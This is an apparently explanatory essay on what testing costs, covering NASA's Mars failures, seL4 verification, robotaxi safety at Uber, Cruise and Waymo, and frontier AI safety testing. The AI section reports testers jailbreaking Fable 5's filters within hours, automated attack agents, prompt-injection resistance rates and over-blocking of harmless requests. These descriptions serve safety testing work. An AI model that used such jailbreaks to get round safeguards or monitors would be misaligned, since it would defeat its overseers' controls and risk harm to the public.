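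NASA finds many of its problems late. In one study covered by the review, average costs had grown 7% by the critical design review, when engineers are supposed to freeze the design, and 28% by launch. The Council suspected that many projects held the design review before the design was ready because the schedule called for it. A project that does this can report progress, but its remaining faults have to be found during integration and testing.

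Averages can also mislead because a few projects have very large overruns. In another study, 11 of 40 missions accounted for about 80% of the cost growth in dollars. More recently, according to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), the Orion crew capsule alone accounts for almost three-quarters of the nearly $4.7 billion in cumulative overruns on NASA's major projects in development.

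### The lost Mars missions and "faster, better, cheaper"

In 1992 NASA's new administrator, Daniel Goldin, began to shift money from a few expensive spacecraft to many small ones, under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". An early success was Mars Pathfinder, which landed safely in 1997 at a total cost of about $265 million. NASA then built Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander for about $328 million together, including launch and operations, but lost both in late 1999.

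Navigators for the Mars Climate Orbiter relied on a contractor's file that reported the push of the thrusters in pound-force seconds. They read the numbers as newton-seconds, which made each push look 4.45 times too small. The spacecraft flew far too low over Mars and was lost. The specification called for metric units, so testing the file against it would have revealed the fault on the ground. Investigators thought the Mars Polar Lander had probably mistaken the jolt of its unfolding legs for touchdown and switched off its engines about 40 metres up. Engineers had not tested the touchdown software with the lander in its flight configuration.

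Both teams were working towards a fixed date. Launch windows for Mars open every 780 days, so a test that overruns by a week can delay a mission by more than two years. The National Research Council found that missions with such deadlines tend to have less cost growth and more failures than others. Teams on these missions sometimes launch with a problem unresolved, which saves money and makes their overruns look smaller.

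In 2000, a review led by the former aerospace executive Thomas Young judged that Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander had been underfunded by at least 30%. NASA spent $193 million developing the two spacecraft, so 30% more would have been about $58 million. If the missions were worth their full cost, including launch and operations, the extra money would have broken even by raising each one's chance of success by 18 percentage points. Testing the orbiter's navigation file would have cost far less than $58 million.

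In his 2001 history of the policy, Howard McCurdy counted 16 missions, ten of which succeeded. The National Research Council's figures allow a rough estimate of NASA's savings. In its set of 40 missions, the 25 launched by 2002 cost an average of about $154 million to develop, and the 15 launched later cost about $316 million. Four of the earlier missions failed, including both Mars spacecraft, and none of the later ones did. Including the cost of the failures, the earlier missions averaged $183 million per success, still well below the later missions' $316 million. Adding a hypothetical $80 million launch cost to every mission raises the two figures to $279 million and $396 million.

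The comparison flatters the cheap missions somewhat, because later spacecraft such as the Spitzer Space Telescope could do more. The earlier group also includes some large missions that were never part of Goldin's experiment. But NASA probably got more successful missions for its money by accepting some failures, even though the particular checks it skipped on the Mars missions were good value. It could make that bargain because nobody was on board and one lost probe did not stop the others from working. (An operator of oil platforms could not accept six failures in 16.)

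### Proving that code is correct

Even a careful team can test only a small fraction of the situations its software might encounter. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. Engineers can instead use *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification for every input.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs. Its developers in Sydney wrote a precise specification of what each operation may do. They then proved that if the code and the specification start in matching states, every step the code can take leads to a state the specification allows, so the guarantee holds for a run of any length. A separate program checked each line of the proof, so nobody had to trust the people who wrote it.

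Heiser (2009), one of the developers, reported that testing had found 16 bugs and verification had found 460. About 160 of the 460 were in the C code, and the rest were split evenly between the design and the specification. Many of these would have been hard to find by testing against the specification, since a test can pass when the specification is wrong.

Heiser put the cost at $6 million, or about $690 for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The research group, Trustworthy Systems, compares this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. At that rate, certifying the kernel would cost $8.7 million and, in the group's view, provide less assurance. The saving is uncertain because the $1,000 figure is a rule of thumb and the developers made the comparison themselves.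 But the project's 25 person-years included ten spent on general tools, and the group expected a second attempt to take less than ten person-years in total.

Ordinary software is still cheaper. The developers' blog, in microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), put verified code at two to three times the cost of low-assurance code. Boehm and Basili's figures suggest how much of this a buyer might recover. They estimated that highly dependable software costs 50% more per line to develop but is much cheaper to maintain. If a line of low-dependability code costs 1 unit to develop, and maintenance takes 70% of the work, the lifetime averages are

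low dependability: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.35

high dependability: 1.5 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.85) = 1.34

The saving on maintenance offsets the extra development cost. If verification doubled the development cost and saved the same amount on maintenance, the second figure would be 1.79, about a third more than for low-dependability code. Preventing failures would have to justify the difference, which it could easily do for a pacemaker but probably not for a photo-sharing app.

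The proof in *seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, the hand-written assembly code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, all worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program and to some security properties, but a faulty chip can still break a verified kernel. The proof also doesn't cover the applications that run on the kernel, and it can't correct a bad specification. Proving that MCAS met its requirements would not have shown that it was safe, because Boeing had specified software that acted on a single sensor. Verification would have been more useful for Mars Climate Orbiter, where the file broke a written rule about units.

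Most of the cost of verifying seL4 was skilled labour. People wrote almost all of its quarter of a million lines of proof, and the first proof alone needed more than 20 lines for each line of C. As of 2026, AI models can write machine-checked proofs, so the 2009 figures are a poor guide to the cost of a similar proof now. The work suits AI unusually well because the checking program rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

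By Heiser's breakdown, designing, writing and debugging the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. Heiser expected a repeat of the verification to take six. If AI did nine-tenths of that verification, the total would fall from 8.2 person-years to 2.8, not counting the cost of computing. Verified code would then cost little more than the same code without a proof. People would still have to read the specification closely, because a proof-checking program will accept a valid proof even if the specification is wrong.

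## Driverless cars: Waymo, Cruise and Uber

Developers of driverless cars have to rely mostly on tests, because a formal proof needs an exact specification and nobody can write one for driving through a city. Uber, Cruise and Waymo all set out to build driverless taxis, or robotaxis, but only Waymo is still doing so.

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work began | 2015 | 2013 | 2009 |
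| Testing approach | Mainly road tests with a human operator | Simulation and supervised driving, mainly in San Francisco | Simulation, closed courses, supervised driving, release city by city |
| Driverless public service | Never | February 2022 to October 2023 | Since October 2020 |
| Main accident | Pedestrian killed, March 2018 | Pedestrian dragged, October 2023 | Child struck, January 2026 |
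| Regulator's response | Arizona suspended testing | California suspended permits | Two federal investigations |
| Money | $457 million in 2018, including other new technology | More than $10 billion from General Motors | About $11 billion from investors by the end of 2024, and over $20 billion since |
| Outcome | Sold in December 2020 | Closed as a robotaxi business in December 2024 | Thousands of cars in 15 cities |

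### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel had been streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside marked crossings.

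Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system during automated driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

That left the operator as the main safeguard, and a few months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Restoring the second operator would have been cheap. For example, 400 extra operators at $60,000 a year would have cost $24 million, about 5% of what Uber spent on driverless cars and other new technology in 2018.

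Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber kept its self-driving cars off public roads everywhere for nine months. In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The crash was one reason for the deal, but Uber was also losing money and the pandemic had cut its taxi business.

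### Cruise's accident and what it left out

Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in February 2022. In August 2023 California let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at any hour. On 2 October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

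Cruise staff met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that the staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it saw the video only up to the car's first stop. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were dangerous and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had also left the dragging out of reports to federal regulators, for which it later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

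Cruise might not have lost its permits over the accident alone. When a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that August, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet but let the rest keep driving. After October, the DMV had reason to doubt any evidence Cruise offered, as the FAA had reason to doubt Boeing's.

The fault was cheap to correct, and Cruise updated the software on 950 cars within weeks, but it never resumed driverless service. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis 413 days after the suspension and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. At that rate, Cruise cost General Motors at least $1.1 billion during the suspension. General Motors also blamed growing competition and the expense of expanding, so if Cruise had been open about the accident, that might only have delayed the closure.

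### How Waymo decides that a service is ready

Waymo reviews its system before releasing major new software, entering a new area or introducing a new vehicle. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, describe the company's twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025). The criteria include cybersecurity, obeying traffic rules, behaviour around pedestrians and how often cars get stuck.

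Before Waymo enters a new city, its engineers run the software through simulated conflicts, such as another car pulling out suddenly. They compare the results with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the danger, and set a minimum score for each group of scenarios. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the engineers choose scenarios to suit the area. The engineers also stage hazards for real cars on a closed course.

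Trained drivers then supervise the cars on public roads. If a driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. They combine real and simulated collisions to predict a crash rate per million miles at each level of severity, and compare it with the rate for human drivers.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes a steering committee and a safety board that oversee the decision to launch. If the review reveals critical problems, the company delays the launch while it addresses them, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Waymo also writes a safety case, as oil companies do, to document the whole process and look for weaknesses in it. But Favarò and colleagues give no numerical pass marks, and the people who decide work for the company, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is.

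### Gradual release as a test

After approval, Waymo still admits passengers gradually. In September 2026 it opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa to a growing share of the tens of thousands of people who had signed up (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Gradual release is a form of safety evaluation, because serious crashes are too rare to measure through supervised driving.

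If human drivers have r serious crashes per million miles, the chance that an equally dangerous car has none in M million miles is

e^(−rM)

If human drivers have r serious crashes per million miles, their chance of driving M million miles without one falls below 5% when M is about 3 ÷ r. In Phoenix r is about 0.1, so a car would need to drive about 30 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was safer than people. In 2017, when Waymo first removed the test drivers there, it had driven fewer than 5 million miles on public roads and was simulating more than a billion miles a year. By 2020, when it opened the service to the public, it had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). Road testing alone could not have justified either step, so Waymo had to rely on simulation and minor incidents, and then learn more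 from a small fleet.

Starting with a small fleet also limits the harm from any fault that the tests missed. Suppose new software causes one serious crash per million miles, and engineers take two weeks to fix it after the first crash. In that time, a fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would average 0.2 further crashes, while a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would average eight unless the company took the cars off the road.

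### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo's published comparison now covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The approximate counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

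Waymo counts all the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, regardless of fault. It compares them with police records of crashes involving human-driven cars in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Police records miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

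Waymo's own researchers did the analysis, but a peer-reviewed journal published an earlier version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and anyone can download the data.

The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. It found 68% fewer crashes than with human drivers, and 81% fewer that caused injury. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily, and it warned that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

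Empty cars are another complication, because a crash cannot injure passengers who aren't there. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that a smaller share of crashes hurt someone for driverless cars than for human-driven ones, but leaving out the empty cars removed about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer, and empty cars probably explain only a small part of the overall reduction.

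Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit per trip. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If two Waymo miles replace one mile in a passenger's own car, injury crashes per trip fall by about 64% instead of 82%. The difference would be smaller if the trip replaced an ordinary taxi ride, because taxis also drive some miles empty.

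Human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars without modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in an insurance study over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains little of Waymo's advantage.

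There is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo prevents deaths. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate they would have only about three over the total distance Waymo has driven. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has had some of its worst recent problems.

### Faults that came back

In May 2026 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company restricted its freeway driving and made corrections, but in November three more cars entered a closed section near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways until it shows that its corrections work. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

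On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police direct traffic. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already finished the update for police signals but was still working on the one for freeways. It reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

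Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also described an NHTSA investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. In late 2025, Waymo released a software update to prevent this, but most of the violations happened afterwards. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating the Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

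Gradual release exposed the freeway fault before anyone was hurt. The repeated failures still suggest a weakness in Waymo's review, because traffic rules are one of its twelve criteria and engineers knew exactly which situations to test. Waymo seems to have done a poor job of confirming that faults were repaired.

The DMV's order was much narrower than the one against Cruise and left Waymo's service on city streets running. Nobody had been injured in the construction zones, and the DMV did not accuse Waymo of hiding anything.

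### Did careful evaluation put Waymo ahead?

Waymo started four years before Cruise and six before Uber. The early start helped, but by 2022 Cruise had caught up in San Francisco, where both companies were offering driverless rides. More time would not have helped Uber much, because it had switched off a braking system that already worked.

Funding does not clearly explain why Waymo outlasted Cruise. Waymo had raised about $11 billion from investors by the end of 2024, close to what General Motors had spent on Cruise, although Google had also paid for Waymo's first decade. Waymo raised its larger sums after Cruise closed, including $16 billion in February 2026 and $5 billion of debt in October. Investors presumably offered this money partly because Waymo's cars had a good record.

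It is harder to rule out that Waymo had better technology than Cruise. Jang counted 455 driverless incidents for Waymo from 2021 to 2024 and 121 for all other companies, mostly Cruise. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period and Cruise about 5 million, so Waymo had roughly 9 incidents per million miles and Cruise had up to 24. But Cruise drove mainly in San Francisco, where human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile as in Phoenix, so the choice of city could explain the whole gap. Better technology also depends heavily on evaluation, because engineers improve a car by fixing the faults they find in testing.

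It was partly luck that the October 2023 accident involved Cruise rather than Waymo, which had driven about 7 million driverless miles by then. If a human driver was equally likely to knock a pedestrian into the path of either company's cars on any given mile, there was about a 40% chance that the car would be Cruise's. Luck does not explain why Cruise's staff failed to mention the dragging. It is also a weak explanation for Uber's fatal crash in March 2018. Uber's test cars had driven about 3 million miles by then, and at the human death rate, the chance of a fatal crash in that distance is under 4%.

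Careful evaluation probably explains why Waymo avoided a crash like Uber's. It is a less convincing explanation for Waymo's lead over Cruise, which also used simulation and supervised driving. Candour with the regulator may have mattered just as much to that lead.

### The cost of waiting

If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, delaying them harms people, just as delaying a good medicine does. Waymo estimates that its cars, driving just over 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, a year's pause at that scale would lead to about 46 more of these crashes. Waymo also cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

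A small safety improvement is hard to prove. To show a 10% reduction in injury crashes by the usual statistical standard, a company would need to drive about 200 million miles, nearly three-quarters of the distance Waymo's driverless service has ever driven. A company that released its cars on a guess that they were safer could find out too late that they were worse drivers than people. RAND's argument also assumes that companies can keep operating the cars, but one badly handled accident ended Cruise's driverless service.

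The crash data now make a long general pause hard to justify on safety grounds for Waymo's cars on the city streets where they already drive. The data don't support the same conclusion for freeways, snowy cities or another company's cars. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). With more than four times as many cars, each week of delay would mean more injuries that the cars could have prevented, but a faulty update would also put more people at risk.

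## What testing a frontier AI model costs

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because the police already record crashes. Developers of frontier AI models have no similar record for the harms they fear most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, so they have to find out what a model can do before deciding whether to release, restrict or withhold it. Wilson's 2024 estimate of $235,000 for a good set of tests now looks low, but money is still the smaller part of what testing requires.

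### From training to release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safety report of more than 300 pages, the *System Card* (2026). The report covers one model in two forms. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is available to anyone, while Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

Testing starts with measuring how much the model could help someone do harm. Testers often use a version that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what the model can do. Many of these capability tests are automated. In one, the model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Other tests need people. For Mythos 5, five teams of three worked on a biological attack scenario with the model's help, and ten chemists, three of whom had only the internet,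 worked on a chemical one. In a third exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease.

In *red-teaming*, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They may look for a *jailbreak*, a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards, or check whether the model does something destructive on its own while working on a harmless task. Outside evaluators repeat some of this work. For Mythos 5, they included METR, an independent research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developer also builds and tests safeguards, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and publishes a report.

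Much of this work can overlap with training. Developers can test copies of a model saved during training, called *snapshots* or *checkpoints*. Anthropic used an early snapshot for its biological and chemical trials. Developers can also write tests, recruit experts and gather examples for filters before the model is finished. They can't finish testing the final model or attack the final safeguards until both exist. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer as typically repeating its tests as a model "nears or completes training", but scores it 0% for frequency because it doesn't commit to any interval.

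An early snapshot of a model may differ from the released version. Louis Berger's modelling of the Miami bridge had a similar limitation, because it covered the finished bridge and the bridge fell when it was half-built. Anthropic did not directly compare its early test version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be similar.

Testing during training also matters because a model can do harm before its release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now requires new models to pass alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, before staff can use them. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before internal use, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The developer could keep training the model during the wait.

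### Days instead of months

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from several months to days. Her article, reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time*, drew on accounts from eight people familiar with the company's testing, who blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient.

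The table draws on that article and on figures from Anthropic's system card, METR's report on GPT-5, and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Released | Time testers had before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Under a week for some |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | About a week |
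| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Four weeks for METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | About a week |
| Claude Fable 5 (cyber safeguards only) | June 2026 | A few hours plus about two days for AISI, with testing unfinished |
| EU code of practice | – | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |

Comparing later models with GPT-4 somewhat exaggerates the fall in testing time, because testers in 2023 had to invent many methods that later testers could reuse. But one GPT-4 tester told Criddle that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, so a one-week test might well have missed them. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

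In a short test, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of the model's abilities. METR relied partly on information from Anthropic and said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were still getting days instead of weeks to test a model. Many also shared a single connection with a cap on its use, so they could not make up the time by running more tests at once. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". The designer of the Miami footbridge had similar power over its checker. In September, Anthropic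 reportedly left AISI out of testing for Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

### Computing, experts and secret flaws

The cheapest tests are sets of questions with known answers. Testing an *agent*, a model that carries out a long task with tools such as a web browser, costs more because each attempt may take hundreds of steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine sets of tasks, or about $490 per model on each set. The most expensive run of GAIA, one of the nine sets, cost $2,829.

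Those prices are for one run each, and agents perform inconsistently. On one set of tasks, agents succeeded on 60% in a single try but only 25% when they had to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to $320,000.

Safety testers need to repeat tests because an attacker may need only one success. If a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a single attempt has a 95% chance of missing that ability. Fifty attempts would miss it about 8% of the time, but cost 50 times as much. Attempts also need to be long enough. AISI found that agents solved more cybersecurity and software tasks with each increase in their computing budget, so a low-budget test can make a model look weaker than it is.

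The cost of testing seems more likely to rise relative to the cost of training than to fall as Wilson expected. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, but the price of running the newest models on the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) estimates that the cost of the most expensive training run rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year. Safety testers have to use the newest models, so their computing bills are probably growing faster than training budgets, although from a tiny base.

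Human testers cost less than one might expect. The crop disease exercise took 12 people 16 hours each. At a hypothetical $200 an hour, their time would cost $38,400, not counting the graders or the staff who designed the exercise. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who could break safeguards similar to Fable 5's. It estimated that their roughly 100,000 attempts took about 1,000 hours, which would cost $200,000 at the same rate.

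Test material can cost much more. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity test using undisclosed software flaws. Published flaws may be in a model's training data, which would let it pass the test from memory. A single undisclosed flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are also bidding for them. Wilson's $235,000 would buy two to four. The flaws for a 40-flaw test would cost $2 million to $4 million, and each would lose much of its value once somebody published it.

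Tests also become obsolete as models improve. Mythos 5 beat the human thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so failure on those tasks can no longer provide reassurance. Anthropic also found that one test in the set had been running on different types of processor, which distorted the scores. It fixed the fault and retested ten models, with about 30 trials for each, and Claude Opus 4.7's score rose by 46%.

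Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Spending more on the existing tests would not remove the uncertainty about whether it would.

### A small share of the money

According to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, thorough capability tests cost millions of dollars a year. Poleg puts the cost of the most expensive training runs in the hundreds of millions. If a developer spent $5 million testing a model that cost $500 million to train, testing would add 1% to the training cost. That is 20 times the share implied by Wilson's $235,000, but still small.

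Delaying a release for testing can cost far more than the tests themselves. Suppose the model took four months to train, and outside evaluators get 20 business days, or four weeks, after training ends. If nothing else is holding up the release, testing lengthens the schedule by almost a quarter. If the new model would earn an extra $5 million a day, the four-week delay costs $140 million in sales, 28 times the price of the tests. The company might recover some of those sales later, unless a rival's model reaches customers first.

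More money can shorten automatic testing, because a company can rent more computers and run a thousand tests at once. But a person looking for a jailbreak has to see how one attempt fails before designing the next, so doubling the number of testers would not necessarily halve the time. AISI's testers broke through Fable 5's safeguards for single questions within hours. After about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of an attack out of the model, and they were still working on longer attacks when Anthropic released it.

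Overlapping testing with training saves far more than cheaper tests would. If the evaluators in the example can do three of their four weeks of testing on a late snapshot of the model, only one week falls after training, and lost sales drop from $140 million to $35 million. Halving the price of the tests would save $2.5 million. The company therefore has a strong reason to test snapshots, and to play down any difference between them and the final model. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the snapshots it tested were "basically identical" to the models it released. A former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested.

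### What safeguards cost, and the releases they allow

Safeguards make every use of the model cost more. In Fable 5, a small detector checks the model's internal signals for signs of a cyberattack in all traffic. It passes suspicious requests to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them. Running the second model only on suspicious requests saves computing. Suppose the detector costs 0.1% as much as answering a request, the second model costs 20%, and the detector flags 5% of requests. The checks would then add 1.1% to the cost of the service, compared with 20% if the second model checked every request.

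OpenAI went further with GPT-6 Astra, and monitors all outside use in which the model can operate tools. It acknowledges a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how a developer divides its computing power, taking computing from customers does not delay future models, but taking it from research on new capabilities does. Monitoring could therefore be expensive without slowing development, if the computing comes from customers.

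Safeguards also block harmless requests. Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, they were triggered on about 8% of the benchmark tasks run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Both figures presumably include some dangerous requests that were rightly blocked, so they are not error rates. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the user gets an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they set up a fallback.

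Anthropic released the model sooner by accepting more false alarms, which meant worse service for some users instead of a delay for everyone. It designed the filters to catch as much as possible and left making them more precise until after the launch. At first, it did not tell users when one filter restricted help with building rival AI models. After complaints, Anthropic made that filter visible and admitted to Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined its filters.

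A new model can be both safer and more useful than the one before it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Fable 5 is the clearest case of safeguards allowing a release. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work because of its capabilities. Mythos 5 was slightly more capable, but Anthropic released it publicly as Fable 5 because new filters blocked most of its dangerous uses. In one test of building cyberattacks, the filters intervened in 407 of 410 attempts. Without the filters, Anthropic would probably have restricted this model too. In the earlier example, a model that earns an extra $5 million a day still earns $4.75 million after losing 5% to false alarms, while a withheld model earns close to nothing.

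A developer can also spread the cost of safeguards over several models. Anthropic, for example, reused Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. At OpenAI, safeguards had become a condition of development as well as release. Astra was so capable at cyberattacks that OpenAI's policy required protections even for internal use, and the company paused work that did not comply.

The benefit depends on the filters withstanding attacks. In the rewards programme, the 100,000 attempts produced no *universal* jailbreak (one that unlocks most kinds of attack) and only two jailbreaks that worked on particular tasks. But participants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, as real attackers might. AISI made quicker progress, which is a reason for caution, although it had not obtained a complete long attack by the release date.

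### Complying with the law

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU AI Act estimated that meeting the act's requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures are for products such as software that sorts job applications. The Commission estimated them before legislators added rules for general-purpose models, so they don't indicate what a frontier developer pays. The main burden for a frontier developer is likely to be time. The code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the act calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which means at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues warn that providing this access takes up staff time and may delay releases.

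American state laws require less before release. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

In 2025, Will Rinehart of the think tank AEI asked several AI models to estimate the work that a draft of the New York law would require. Their estimates ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, that is $220,000 to $560,000, or at most about 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. These are guesses by language models about a bill that legislators later amended, so only the order of magnitude is useful. California's law imposes similar duties, so complying with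 it probably costs about as much.

Complying with Illinois law could cost more. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit that only reviews the developer's records might cost little more than the paperwork, but one that repeats the dangerous-capability tests would incur the computing costs described above.

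Some proposals would cost less than testing. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want large developers to publish a small model trained in the same way as each frontier model, so that outsiders can study it. They estimate that computing and hosting would cost about $93,000 per release, not counting staff. All four authors work for the company Martian.

### AI that does the checking

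Developers already use AI to attack their own models, which costs far less than hiring people to make as many attempts. Anthropic built an agent that tries to get Fable 5 to carry out a cyberattack. The agent has up to 400 turns per attempt and starts again when the filters block it. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in a web page or document, up from 96.23% for its predecessor.

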